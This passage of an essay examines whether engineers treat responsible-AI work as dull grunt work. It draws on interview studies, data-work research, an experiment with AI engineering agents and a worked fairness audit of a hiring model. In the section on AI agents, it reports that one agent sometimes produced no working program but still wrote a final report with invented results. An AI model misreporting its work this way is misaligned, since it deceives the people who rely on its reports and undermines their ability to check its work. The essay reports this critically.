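# Responsible-AI work as grunt work or technical challenge, and what changes engineers' priorities

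## The interview study that reported responsible-AI work is seen as grunt work

Responsible AI (RAI) is work inside organisations to find, measure and reduce the harms that AI systems cause, such as unfair treatment of some groups of people, decisions that nobody can explain, and loss of privacy. Large technology companies employ people to do this work and commit to it in their published principles, but in practice new features and launch dates tend to take priority. Researchers usually blame tight budgets, short deadlines and weak regulation. Another explanation is that engineers see RAI as grunt work, meaning necessary but boring, low in status and requiring little skill. If so, an easy remedy may be to tell engineers that the problems are technically hard, so that they want to solve them.

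A 2023 interview study reported in a few sentences that responsible-AI work is seen as grunt work. Those sentences contain several claims, and the study supports some of them much better than others.

### What the work consists of

The most familiar task is the bias test. An engineer runs a model on data about different groups of people, such as men and women applying for the same loan, compares the results, and decides whether a gap matters and what to do about it. Other tasks consist of writing, which someone could easily find dull. A model card is a short standard document stating what a model is for and how well it works for different groups. An impact assessment lists the people a system could hurt. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (Nahar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reproduces part of the template that Microsoft uses. For each fairness goal, the engineer fills in a table with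 columns for who the system could affect, which demographic groups deserve priority, and how the system might affect them. If the goal does not apply, the engineer writes "N/A".

Responsible-AI work also includes reviews before launch. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) lists more than 450 reviews of sensitive uses between July 2025 and June 2026, and reviews of nearly 2,500 generative-AI products and features before release. Microsoft and Google also run red teams, whose members attack a system to find out how it fails. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) counts over 350 such exercises in 2025 by its content team alone. People probably don't see red teaming as grunt work, so the label doesn't fit everything that companies count as responsible AI.

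Specialists now do much of this work. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) trace a shift across 161 studies from self-appointed advocates to people in dedicated jobs. But ordinary engineers still build the models, and they also get much of the testing and form-filling. More than 3,000 engineers attended Microsoft's recent workshops on threat modelling for AI agents, which means working out in advance how the agents could go wrong. The argument about grunt work is mainly about ordinary engineers, who have other work to do.

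### Sixteen interviews about what moves companies

In *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*, Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024) studied what had persuaded companies to put more resources into responsible AI. Between July and September 2023 they interviewed 16 people at 13 companies in finance, healthcare, entertainment, manufacturing and other industries. Half worked at companies with more than 50,000 employees. Ten were scientists or engineers, two worked in product roles and four were managers or executives. All of them either had some control over how their company prioritized this work or could see how it made the decision.

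The researchers found participants through their own networks, social media and referrals, and interviewed each for 30 to 60 minutes. They sorted 967 short labels from the interviews into six themes. Two of the three authors disclose that they worked for a company in the responsible-AI business. Wang and colleagues published the paper in October 2024, in the proceedings of the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society.

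Fear was the main motive participants described, and the first two themes are both outside pressures, publicity and regulation. Every participant cited bad press as a major reason for companies to act, and six said it helped to have a list of other firms' public failures at hand. Nearly all mentioned the law, mainly because of the fines, though some added that rules against collecting sensitive personal data make unfairness harder to measure.

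The other four themes are closer to the company itself. The third is its legal form and finances. Outside grants gave two participants' companies time for fairness projects, while hiring pauses left employees elsewhere overworked. The fourth is commercial advantage. A firm that cannot afford to compete on generative AI may be able to compete on responsibility, but ten participants said that responsible-AI work comes second to the product's usefulness and to revenue. The fifth is culture and individuals. One chief executive was inspired by attending an academic conference on fairness, but more often the work falls to employees from marginalised groups, who do it as volunteers and without career benefit. The last theme is the effort the work takes, and the grunt-work claim takes up part of one paragraph in that discussion.

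### What the seven participants said

In that paragraph, Wang and colleagues write that individual employees dislike responsible-AI work because it delays launches, creates paperwork, and does not interest them.

Delays are hard on teams because they often hear about a fairness concern when they already consider the product ready. A participant from a large financial firm said specialists there cannot join every project from the start, because thousands of teams work on thousands of models, about 80% of which never leave the trial stage. A participant from a social media company used "time-boxes" as a compromise. The team agrees to postpone its launch by a fixed number of weeks and has to show that it is working on the problem during that time. Teams accept this because they know when the delay will end. The weakness is that the team only has to show effort, so it can still launch a biased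 product that harms users.

One participant, P5, who worked at a large manufacturer, used people's dislike of paperwork as leverage. P5 offered to cut compliance forms for teams that could show they were already addressing responsible-AI concerns, and pressured the others with more forms.

The same participant remarked that some engineers just want to work on what they find technically interesting, sometimes even ahead of what customers explicitly ask for. Seven participants "all say that people see RAI as grunt work", and that if the work were "intellectually interesting, it might be more prioritized". The paper adds that "RAI presents genuinely challenging technical problems" and that often "this just needs to be made clear to practitioners". It predicts that much of the individual resistance would go away if the delays seemed reasonable, the paperwork useful and the work technically interesting,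 and that much of this depends on how the work is framed.

The seven interviewees were describing what "people" think, which in most cases presumably means their colleagues. The paper does not quote any of them on the point, so a reader cannot tell whether they had one incident in mind or a general impression. The published interview guide did not include a question about boredom or technical interest. That seven of the 16 raised the same complaint without a standard question about it suggests that the complaint is common, at least among those who promote this work. But the other nine may have agreed, disagreed or never thought about it, so the figure cannot be used to estimate how many engineers feel this way.

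Nine participants said that easy interventions are far more likely to be adopted, and five of those nine were also among the seven who spoke of grunt work. One participant from an electronics company tried to win support for an internal review by calling it quick and easy. It is awkward to tell a product team that the review takes no time while telling its engineers that the problem is deep, and the paper does not discuss this tension. Perhaps each message works on a different audience, since a manager with a launch date wants a quick review and an engineer choosing a project wants a hard problem. But managers and engineers often attend the same meetings, so they may hear both messages.

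The interview study asks whether it is right to make fairness problems more interesting and "fun" so that developers will work on them. It answers "Perhaps not", out of concern that this would accommodate companies as they are instead of changing them, but keeps the idea as one option among many. The concern is fair, but it is a moral one and assumes that the method would work.

### Four claims in two sentences

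Set out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Engineers find responsible-AI work dull.
2. Because they find it dull, it gets lower priority.
3. The problems are in fact hard and interesting.
4. Telling engineers so raises the priority of the work.

Someone could accept the first three and still reject the last. Each also needs its own kind of evidence.

To show that engineers find responsible-AI work dull, researchers have to ask engineers themselves about particular tasks and compare their answers with what they say about the rest of their jobs, because plenty of ordinary engineering is tedious too. Engineers' answers so far are mixed. *Fairness-in-the-Workflow* (Yan, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 11 machine-learning practitioners at seven very large technology companies who build recommender systems, the software that picks which videos, posts or products a user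 sees. All 11 were personally interested in making their models fairer. Their accounts are firsthand, though people who agree to such an interview may well care more than their colleagues do.

Nahar and colleagues found a further problem when they spent about 22 hours observing meetings and working sessions at one organisation in 2023. Data scientists there treated responsible AI as extra paperwork, much like grunt work, but they also thought it had nothing to do with them. One skipped the fairness section of a design template and filled in only the part on data sources that she needed for her immediate task. Another, asked about possible concerns, immediately said the project had none. For engineers like these, dullness is only part of the reason they neglect the work. Hearing how difficult a problem is will not attract someone who believes her model doesn't have it.

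Fairness work can have low priority even when engineers do not find it dull. The recommender engineers were interested in fairness, but all of them spent 10% of their time or less on it. One wished for more time but accepted the split, because improving the metrics that the organisation considered important had more impact. Most were neutral about doing more. This suggests that making the work less boring would not, by itself, free up many hours, though boredom may well lower its priority further. The size of that effect is hard to tell without comparing tasks that differ in how interesting they are but carry the same pay, deadline and credit.

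Part of the difficulty is that "priorities" can mean the engineer's own or those of the company that decides how the engineer spends the week. An appeal to technical interest can change what an engineer volunteers for, how carefully he runs a test, and perhaps which team he joins. But any change to the launch schedule depends on someone who may never have heard the appeal.

Opinion surveys will not settle whether the problems are hard, but carrying out a real audit would show where the work calls for mathematics or judgment. A task can also be hard without being interesting, because the data are missing or because two departments disagree about who owns it. Microsoft's three-column table sounds like a form to fill in, but Yan and colleagues heard about systems with thousands of user groups and far too little data on most of them, which sounds like a research problem.

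The last claim, that describing the work as a hard technical problem raises its priority, is causal. To test it, researchers would need to give similar engineers the same task, pay and deadline, describe the task that way to a randomly chosen group, and record what all the engineers do next. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, only two included controlled experiments of any kind.

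Nahar and colleagues tested whether what practitioners read affects their engagement with responsible AI, though the reading was about harm, not technical challenge. They asked 29 practitioners, most without a prior commitment to responsible AI, to look for possible harms in their own projects. Everyone did one task unaided. For a second task, the researchers randomly assigned them to read either plain stories of AI harm or vivid, surprising ones built around the participant's own system. The average time rose from 7.5 minutes on the first task to 8.3 on the second for those who read plain stories, and from 5.4 to 16.6 for those who read vivid ones. What people read did change how long they worked, but they were thinking aloud in front of a researcher, and the researchers warn that they measured short-term engagement.

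The interviews by Wang and colleagues could not have supplied this kind of evidence, however well they were conducted. The participants knew how priorities got set, so they were well placed to describe the arguments people use inside companies, but not what would have happened without those arguments. Someone who pitches a fairness project and sees it approved cannot know whether the approval came from the pitch, a newspaper story the week before, or a new boss. The study also sought out past successes, so failed pitches were less likely to appear. The paper describes no team that took up the work after someone presented it as a hard technical problem, and the seven offered only a conjecture about what "might" happen.

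### Changing the description, the task or the reward

The argument draws on the psychological idea of intrinsic motivation, which means doing a task because it is interesting or satisfying rather than for an outside reward. An engineer who stays late to work on an interesting bug is intrinsically motivated, and so is one who tests for bias because she thinks discrimination is wrong. One participant in the study by Wang and colleagues reported that appealing to colleagues' morals often worked. The proposal to present fairness as a technical challenge relies instead on the pleasure of solving a puzzle.

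That pleasure is not always a reliable guide. If engineers sometimes put interesting work ahead of what customers want, they may also put the interesting part of fairness ahead of the part that protects people. Another participant had seen a similar problem, in which people sometimes start measuring fairness because it interests them and use a definition that the company has already rejected or one with its own drawbacks.

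A company that wants more responsible-AI work done can change how it describes the task, the task itself, or what people get for doing it. For example, an engineer might run a bias test every three months. The company could present the test as an unsolved problem in estimating error rates for very small groups, without changing the test, the pay or the deadline. It could redesign the job, for instance by having software produce the routine tables so that the engineer spends the time on what the gaps mean. Or it could add an incentive, such as credit towards promotion or a rule against launching until the test is done. Any of these might get the test done more carefully, but only an improvement from the new description alone would show that it was enough to make the difficulty "clear to practitioners".

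The interviews mix changes in how the work is described with changes to the work itself. The manufacturer's offer of fewer forms was an incentive, and had nothing to do with how anyone described the work. The participant who called the review quick and easy had also, by the same account, pared it down. Wang and colleagues write that much of the remedy can be in the framing, but their example includes streamlined paperwork. Shortening a form changes the task, so engineers who complain less afterwards may do so simply because the form is shorter.

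## Data work: what happens to tasks engineers find dull

A machine-learning model learns from examples, and somebody has to collect those examples, label them, correct the mistakes and record where the examples came from. People in the field call this data work, and engineers found it dull long before anyone asked them to run bias tests. Data work matters for fairness because a model trained on few examples of dark-skinned patients will usually diagnose them less well, even if the rest of its design is good.

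*Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021) describes in detail how this work gets neglected. The researchers, all at Google, interviewed 53 people who were building AI for uses where mistakes can do serious harm, such as cancer diagnosis, landslide detection and lending. Twenty-three worked in India or on projects there, 16 in the United States and 14 in East and West Africa. More than half were at startups. The interviews lasted about 75 minutes each and covered incentives as well as the data.

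### From missing records to misplaced patrols

Sambasivan and colleagues define data cascades as "compounding events causing negative, downstream effects from data issues", which leave a project with technical debt (extra work created by earlier shortcuts). A fault in the data grows as other people build on it. Of the 53 participants, 92% had experienced at least one cascade, and 24 reported two or more in a single project.

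One participant, who worked on wildlife conservation in India, had built a model to predict where poachers would strike. Once it was in use, patrollers said the predicted places were wrong. The team went through the predictions with them and learned that most poaching attacks were missing from the data. There were already too few patrollers, and following the model could have concentrated them in certain areas and left poachers free to move to others. Sambasivan and colleagues describe this as a risk and do not report any animals lost because of it.

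An ordinary test would probably have missed the problem. Engineers usually test a model by holding back part of their data and checking how well the model predicts it. But if most attacks were never recorded, the held-back data lacks them too, and a model can score well without any data on most of the poaching. Wildlife practitioners told the researchers that they had to go back and collect facts nobody had recorded, including where the water sources were and whether a person in the area was a villager, a wildlife professional or a poacher.

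Sambasivan and colleagues sort the cascades by what set them off. Some participants had met more than one kind.

| What set off the cascade | Share of participants | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The real world was messier than the training data, or it changed | 54.7% | Weather moves a traffic camera slightly, and the model stops detecting violations |
| Engineers made decisions about data from a field they did not know | 43.4% | The poaching model lacks most of the attacks |
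| The people collecting the data had other priorities or little reward | 32.1% | A tracking app on the wrong setting records a position every hour instead of every five minutes |
| Nobody had documented the data properly | 20.8% | A medical-robotics project loses four months of data |

The most common kind of data problem has little to do with engineers finding the work dull. For example, wind can move a camera, although a team that took data more seriously might have checked the camera more often.

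Documentation is a better example of tedious work that proves useful. An American aquaculture team had a rare opportunity to collect data in a Nordic ocean, and their notes were so detailed that they included the time of a lunch break. When the team later had to diagnose a fault in the data, that entry let them save a large part of the dataset.

### Dull, unrewarded or never taught

The study's participants talked a great deal about rewards when they explained why data work suffers, though its title, taken from a participant who worked in healthcare in India, sounds like a remark about what people enjoy. New models lead to publications, which bring citations and help people get jobs and research residencies. Improvements to data are hard to track and therefore hard to reward. Clients expected "magic" and were reluctant to pay for careful collection and labelling, and some participants tuned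 their models to look good in client demonstrations.

Engineers also lacked a way to show that they had improved a dataset. Data had no standard scores like the accuracy scores used for models, so practitioners judged it by how well the whole system performed. That can reward the wrong choice. Some eye-disease models trained on spotless images scored well but failed in real use when small specks of dust appeared on the images. Cascades like this took up to two or three years to show, and by then the people who had skipped the dull work might well have changed jobs.

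Many participants did not know how to do the work. Nearly three-quarters had to collect data from scratch, many admitted they were unprepared for it, and some gave up on their projects. Their courses had used small, clean datasets and had taught them little about designing a labelling task or finding gaps in the data. An engineer who avoids a task because she never learned how to do it may look bored to her colleagues, but telling her that it is a hard technical problem would confirm her fears about it.

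The best evidence for separating dullness from lack of reward comes from field data collectors. A startup founder in India recalled a community health worker who collected good data at first but then stopped bothering. The worker earned 3,000 rupees a month either way. The task was presumably no duller than before, but the worker had learned that doing it well brought no extra pay. This is one second-hand story, though other participants described similar problems. In a few cases, field workers who received no payment for the data, or a fee for each task, made data up. Paying generously did not always improve the data either, since it sometimes led collectors to gather too much of one kind, which skewed the dataset.

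Some teams tried explanation instead. One participant found that between a quarter and a third of doctors' recordings were under ten minutes, too short to use in the analysis, so the team had to explain to the doctors why length mattered. Another gave data collectors live indicators of quality and reported that quality rose. These examples are the closest the study comes to testing framing. But the doctors were told the purpose of the task, and nobody tried to interest them in its difficulty. The live indicators changed the task itself, because collectors could immediately see whether they were doing it properly.

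Sambasivan and colleagues found that data cascades were nearly universal, even though the AI practitioners understood the importance of good data and had a deep moral commitment to the people their systems served. Indifference was therefore not the main problem, which counts against any remedy that works only by making engineers care more. The finding leaves open how much boredom contributes.

The researchers' proposed remedies mostly concern rewards and measurement. *Data Cascades in Machine Learning* (Sambasivan, 2021), a summary for Google's research blog, calls for standard measures of how faithfully a dataset represents the world, and for employers to reward people who collect, clean and maintain data. The full study adds that companies should count this work in promotions and that conferences should treat research on data as mainstream science. The conference proposal is partly a change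 of framing, because it would present the work as more intellectual than engineers now think it is, but it would also reward researchers with publications.

Data work can be both tedious and difficult. Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets*, interviewed 30 people who had built datasets with fairness in mind. One spent two years downloading material by hand, "clicking and clicking", because the sites did not allow automatic collection. Others had to choose categories for gender or region when every option misdescribed someone. Another worried that settling disagreements between labellers by majority vote would stifle minority views on subjective questions. These problems are hard, but a better algorithm would not solve most of them, so the work might disappoint an engineer who wanted a technical challenge.

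### How strongly interest pulls technical workers

The case for presenting fairness as a technical challenge depends on technical people caring a lot about interesting work. There is good evidence that they do, some of it from salaries. Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, asked whether scientists accept lower pay for jobs that leave them more room to do science. Comparing salaries between scientists would mislead, because the most able can get both more money and more freedom. Stern therefore compared the salaries that different employers offered to the same scientist. This was possible because many scientists receive several offers before accepting a job.

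Stern found that job offers to postdoctoral biologists paid less when they gave more room for science. The pattern held for jobs outside universities alone. It depended on comparing offers made to the same scientist, which suggests that differences in ability obscure it in comparisons between scientists. Biologists may accept lower pay partly because publishing builds a reputation that will help them get their next job. Stern studied choices between jobs, though, and an engineer who would take a pay cut to do research might still do whatever her manager asks day to day.

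Open-source programmers come closer to the engineers in question, because they write software that anyone may use and change, and many do so without pay. In *Why Hackers Do What They Do*, Lakhani and Wolf (2005) surveyed 684 of them from 287 projects in 2001 and 2002. About a third of the developers they contacted replied. On average, respondents spent 14 hours a week on open-source work, and 87% received no direct payment for the project they described. More than 61% said this project was at least as creative as anything they had ever done. Of the motives the study examined, this feeling of creativity was the strongest driver of effort.

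About 17% of respondents worked on the project during office hours while neglecting their official job. Interest can evidently change an engineer's priorities without changing the employer's. But pay mattered too. Lakhani and Wolf counted about 40% of respondents as paid, mostly because a supervisor knew they were contributing at work. The paid group worked nearly 18 hours a week on open-source projects, compared with nearly 12 for volunteers, although the two groups felt equally creative. The survey reached only people who had already joined a project they liked, and people who work long hours on something may come to see it as more creative.

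These programmers had also found the work interesting from doing it, rather than from being told that it was. Lakhani and Wolf draw on a psychological theory that people become absorbed in a task when its difficulty matches their skill. They get bored if it is too easy and anxious if it is too hard. If the theory is right, calling fairness work hard should attract engineers who feel able to do it and put off those who don't. The second group may well include the practitioners with no training in data collection.

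Dull open-source work also gets done. Lakhani and von Hippel (2000), in *How Open Source software works*, studied volunteers who answered questions about Apache, a program that ran more than 60% of the world's websites at the time. Apache's developers refused to offer official support because they did not want "a flood of trivial questions". Users helped each other on a public forum instead, and this worked well.

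The helpers spent most of their effort reading through questions to find ones they could answer, and they did that mainly to learn about problems they might meet themselves. They already knew the answers to the questions they chose, and writing one down took one to five minutes. The dull task got done because it added very little work to something they wanted to do anyway, so they did not need to find support interesting or be unusually generous. The forum relied on relatively few helpers, though, and Lakhani and von Hippel doubted that it could handle many more questions.

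A company could try the same with fairness. Engineers already study a model's mistakes to improve it, and a tool that broke those mistakes down by group in the same window would add a few minutes to that work. They would not need to find the breakdown interesting. The method would not help with tasks that can't be attached to work engineers already have reason to do, such as spending two years downloading records.

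### What fairness practitioners say about their own work

The recommender-system engineers in the study by Yan and colleagues did not find fairness work especially pleasant. One said that looking for hidden biases before a launch "is not fun." Another called the work "tiring but really rewarding". The study appeared in 2025, but the interviews date from 2022, before generative AI changed much of the job.

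They valued the work largely for moral reasons. One engineer explained that the system served millions of people and that discrimination could greatly affect their lives. Research on COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, had also moved this engineer. A 2016 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica had found that the program overestimated the risk for Black defendants. Concern about harm to people motivated the engineer, who saw the difficulty of the work as something to put up with.

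That motivation had the same limits as in data work. One engineer said the harm from a previous employer's platform was not that bad and that there was no incentive to spend half the team's time removing bias. Another engineer's team would normally just drop a single input from a model if the company's fairness specialists recommended it, but a fix that needed a lot of work required a broader discussion. Most participants had some choice about whether to follow such advice. By contrast, they praised the legal team because its rules were clear and it explained the reasons for them. Engineers might give fairness work higher priority if the specialists could give them equally clear instructions, even dull ones.

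For *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025) conducted 26 interviews with practitioners whose work covered 23 countries. These teams also often put fairness behind model performance, deadlines and missing features. Some participants at first confused fairness with accuracy. The obstacles that Boufaied and colleagues summarise include unclear definitions, weak support for measurement and lack of time. They do not list boredom, but the interviews were about how teams handle fairness requirements and were not designed to find out what engineers enjoy.

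An engineer facing a deadline has little reason to run a fairness test instead of building a missing feature, even if she finds the test more interesting. Users will notice the missing feature on the first day, but they may never learn that the model works worse for some of them.

### Giving the tedious parts to AI agents

If boredom is the obstacle, a company may be able to give the work to AI agents, programs built on language models that carry out long tasks on their own, instead of making it attractive to engineers. One recommender engineer complained that he could not look through thousands of user groups to make sure a model was fair to all of them. An agent could check them all and then draft the documentation.

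How well agents do this depends heavily on their instructions. In *Be Fair! Can Machine Learning Engineering Agents Adhere to Fairness Constraints?*, Richter, Stoyanovich and Schelter (2026) asked two agents to build programs that detect skin cancer in photographs. The agents received more than 17,000 training images with labels for skin tone. The researchers then tested the programs on 656 other images, balanced between light and dark skin.

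The experiment used four versions of the request. The plainest came from an imaginary dermatologist who wanted a model that could tell malignant growths from benign ones. The second added "Be fair towards skin tone." The third defined the goal as minimising the gap in performance between light and dark skin without making the model worse overall. The most detailed version also suggested methods, such as giving more weight to images of under-represented groups. Two agents each attempted every version seven times, for a total of 56 runs.

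Politely asking the agents to be fair had almost no effect. One agent, AIDE, still ignored the skin-tone labels. When AIDE was given an exact goal, three of its seven programs measured fairness correctly and tried to improve it. When it was given suggested methods, all seven did. The other agent, Amazon's MLZero, added explicit weighting by skin tone in only two of seven attempts, even with the methods spelled out.

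None of this made the models reliably fairer. Richter and colleagues measured performance by the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen malignant image above a randomly chosen benign one, so guessing scores 50%. For the darkest skin, the models often did little better than guessing. Giving those images more weight was apparently not enough for a model to learn what cancer looks like on dark skin. Every agent's program scored at least ten points below a panel of dermatologists. Human experts had also written a program that was much fairer than anything the agents produced. Their solution included cleaning the data, a chore that engineers avoid, by removing duplicates and noisy images.

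Sometimes AIDE failed to run any working program but still wrote a final report with invented results. A fairness report with invented results is worse than an empty form, because anyone can see from an empty form that nobody has done the test. Somebody therefore has to check the agent's work, and reading a long automatic report is itself fairly dull and brings little prestige.

The agents ran on GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, OpenAI models from 2025. Current models are much better at programming and would probably avoid most of the broken code. They may also account for skin tone without such detailed instructions. The results are therefore a poor guide to how well today's agents would do, but they do show that deciding what to measure mattered. AIDE addressed fairness seriously only in the runs where a person had already made that decision.

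Other gaps lie outside the data that an agent receives. Engineers have had automatic checks for years, such as Data Linter, which inspects a dataset for likely problems and suggests fixes. Sambasivan and colleagues observe that such research has concentrated on cleaning data, but their interviewees also described problems that arose when people first created the data and after the system went live. No agent could work out when a lunch break happened if nobody recorded it. A good agent might have noticed that the poaching records looked thin, but somebody would still have had to ask the patrollers.

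Agents could still save a lot of time, which matters when engineers spend a tenth of their week or less on fairness. Using agents could also show whether engineers skipped bias tests mainly because the tests were tedious. If so, companies with capable agents should soon run many more tests and fix the problems they find. If engineers skipped the tests because nobody rewarded the work, those companies will run more tests but launch on schedule without fixing the problems.

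## Auditing a hiring model: how hard the technical problem is

A bias test, whether run by a person or an AI agent, can take a few minutes of arithmetic or turn into a research project. If nearly all of the work is simple, telling engineers that fairness is a hard technical problem will not convince them for long. Working through a single audit from start to finish is one way to see how hard the work is.

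Hiring is a good example because mistakes deny people jobs and courts are already involved. In June 2026, a federal judge in California ruled that Workday must face claims that its screening software discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports that nearly all Fortune 500 companies use that software. New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023.

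Suppose a company has a model that reads applications and shortlists some of them for a recruiter. An engineer has to find out whether it treats two groups fairly. She has records of 1,000 past applicants from each group and knows which were qualified. There were 500 qualified applicants in group A and 200 in group B.

### Four definitions of a fair shortlist

The engineer first needs a fairness metric, a formula that compares the model's results across groups. She has at least four to choose from.

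- Demographic parity: the model shortlists the same share of each group.
- Equal true-positive rates: a qualified applicant has the same chance of making the shortlist in either group.
- Equal false-positive rates: an unqualified applicant has the same chance of making the shortlist in either group.
- Equal precision: the same share of shortlisted people are qualified in either group.

All four sound reasonable, and someone new to the subject might expect a fair model to satisfy them all. Here are the engineer's results.

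| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qualified applicants | 500 | 200 |
| Qualified and shortlisted | 400 | 160 |
| Unqualified and shortlisted | 100 | 40 |
| Share of the group shortlisted | 50% | 20% |
| True-positive rate | 400/500 = 0.80 | 160/200 = 0.80 |
| Precision | 400/500 = 0.80 | 160/200 = 0.80 |
| False-positive rate | 100/500 = 0.20 | 40/800 = 0.05 |

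The model shortlists 80% of the qualified people in each group, and 80% of the people it shortlists from each group are qualified. But an unqualified applicant from group A is four times as likely to be shortlisted as one from group B. The model also fails demographic parity, because applicants from group B are 0.4 times as likely to be shortlisted as applicants from group A. Under long-standing US employment guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign.

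### Why the rates cannot all match

The engineer cannot fix the gap in false-positive rates by finding a bug. It follows from the other numbers. Let p be the share of a group that is qualified (its base rate), and let TPR, FPR and PPV stand for the true-positive rate, the false-positive rate and precision. In a group of N applicants, pN are qualified, and the model shortlists TPR × pN of them. Each qualified person on the shortlist comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV unqualified ones, which at a precision of 0.8 is one for every four. Multiplying the two gives the number of unqualified people on the shortlist. Dividing that by all the unqualified applicants, (1 − p)N, gives

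FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

The false-positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 for group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05 for group B. If two groups have the same precision and true-positive rate but different base rates, their false-positive rates have to differ, unless precision is 1, meaning the model never shortlists anyone unqualified.

In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) used this equation to explain the dispute over COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending. ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white defendants who did not reoffend to have received a high-risk score. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a high-risk score was equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were correct. In the data, from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended,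 so a score that was equally reliable for both groups had to produce unequal errors.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for models that give each person a probability instead of a yes or no. They required the probabilities to be accurate within each group, and people with the same true outcome to receive the same average score whichever group they belonged to. A model can meet these conditions together only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. Even meeting them approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates.

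The engineer can still choose where the errors fall. A different model might have a true-positive rate of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.2 in both groups. It would shortlist 160 qualified and 160 unqualified people from group B, so its precision there would drop to 50%. Kleinberg and colleagues warn that if the same result means different things for different groups, the person using it has a reason to treat the groups differently. A recruiter might start to distrust every shortlisted applicant from group B.

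Demographic parity also has drawbacks. Taking 350 people from each group would keep the shortlist at 700, but it would leave out at least 150 qualified applicants from group A, and at least 150 of the 350 from group B would be unqualified. Even a perfect model would fail demographic parity here, because it would shortlist 500 people from group A and 200 from group B.

None of this is hard to calculate. Discovering the conflict took research in 2016, but an engineer can now reproduce it with a spreadsheet and school algebra.

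### Too few people in each subgroup

Looking at combinations of characteristics makes the statistics harder, but the engineer has good reason to do it. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) cites an experiment in which several leading language models gave higher scores to women but lower scores to Black men. A test that compared only men with women, or only Black with white applicants, could miss that pattern.

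Suppose she records five yes-or-no attributes, such as whether an applicant is a woman, is over 40 or has a disability. These make 2⁵ = 32 subgroups. Even if her 2,000 test cases are spread evenly, each subgroup has only about 62 people. If half of them are qualified, she has about 31 people from whom to estimate that subgroup's true-positive rate.

The usual margin of error for a rate r measured on n people is 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n). With a rate of 0.8 and 31 people, that is 14 percentage points either way, so the model might really find anywhere from 66% to 94% of the qualified people in this subgroup. In a subgroup where only a fifth are qualified, she has about 12 people and a margin of about 23 points. That puts the top of the range above 100%, a sign that the formula no longer works for so few people.

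She is also checking 32 subgroups, so with margins that hold 95% of the time, one or two will probably fall outside them by chance, and she could spend weeks on a problem that doesn't exist. Cutting the margin to five points would take about 246 qualified people per subgroup, or nearly 16,000 test cases in all. She would need more in practice, because real applicants aren't spread evenly across subgroups.

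*KAISEN* (2026) describes the same difficulty in an audit of models that predict patients' medical risks. In simulations, a standard test detected a true gap of five points only 9% of the time with 500 patients per group, and 73% of the time with 8,000. The median subgroup in the actual data had 308 patients, and the smallest, Black patients without insurance, had 30.

A subgroup may be too small to ever prove bias. If a model rejects half of all applicants, four rejections out of four would happen by luck about 6% of the time, just above the 5% that statisticians usually allow. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates this boundary for groups of any size. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers planted a 15-point gap in the data. Their method confirmed the gap in about 9% of runs when the subgroup had five members and in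 about 95% when it had 120. The paper recommends calling a subgroup unresolved, rather than fair, if the test finds nothing.

*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) gets more out of small samples by estimating all the subgroups together instead of one at a time. The estimate for older disabled women can then draw on data about older women and about disabled people generally. The paper reports reliable estimates for groups of fewer than 25. But the method assumes that the attributes combine in a fairly regular way, so it might hide the unusual treatment of a subgroup that the engineer is looking for. Choosing between this method and noisier separate estimates takes statistical skill.

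### Correcting a test set that does not match the applicants

The engineer's records may also contain the wrong mix of people. Say she has records of 1,000 qualified past applicants, of whom 900 had worked at a large company and 100 had not. Her employer now plans to recruit more widely and expects half of its qualified applicants to have large-company experience. The model finds 90% of the qualified applicants with that experience and 60% of those without it.

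Counting everyone equally, she gets 810 + 60 = 870 out of 1,000, or 87%. But that figure reflects the old mix of applicants. To correct it, she gives each person a weight equal to their background's share of future applicants divided by its share of the test set. People with large-company experience get a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and the others get 0.5/0.1, or 5. Each background now counts as 500 people, and the corrected rate is 75%.

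The correction makes the estimate less certain, because half of it now depends on 100 people. The margin of error is about five points, versus under three for 1,000 people sampled in the right proportions. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) describes the same trade-off in model training, where weights reduce bias but make the results more variable. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) notes that the errors can become excessively large when the sample is badly skewed.

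Often nobody knows the right proportions. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives a standard solution. The engineer trains a second model to tell old records from new applications, then gives more weight to the old records that look most like the new applications. She can cap the weights so that a few records do not dominate the result. An engineer who has taken a statistics course could do this in an afternoon.

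Weighting cannot help, however, if the records contain nobody of a certain kind, because there is nothing to weight. Hiring data often have this gap. A company knows how well people did the job only if it hired them, so if it always rejected applicants without a degree, it has no record of how they would have performed. The engineer would have to collect new information, for example by having experts assess some of the rejected applications, which is the kind of data work engineers tend to avoid.

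### When the screener is a language model

Many employers now use general-purpose language models to assess CVs. These models are easier to test in one respect, because the engineer can create her own test cases. She can write a CV, change the name, and submit both versions, repeating this as often as her budget allows.

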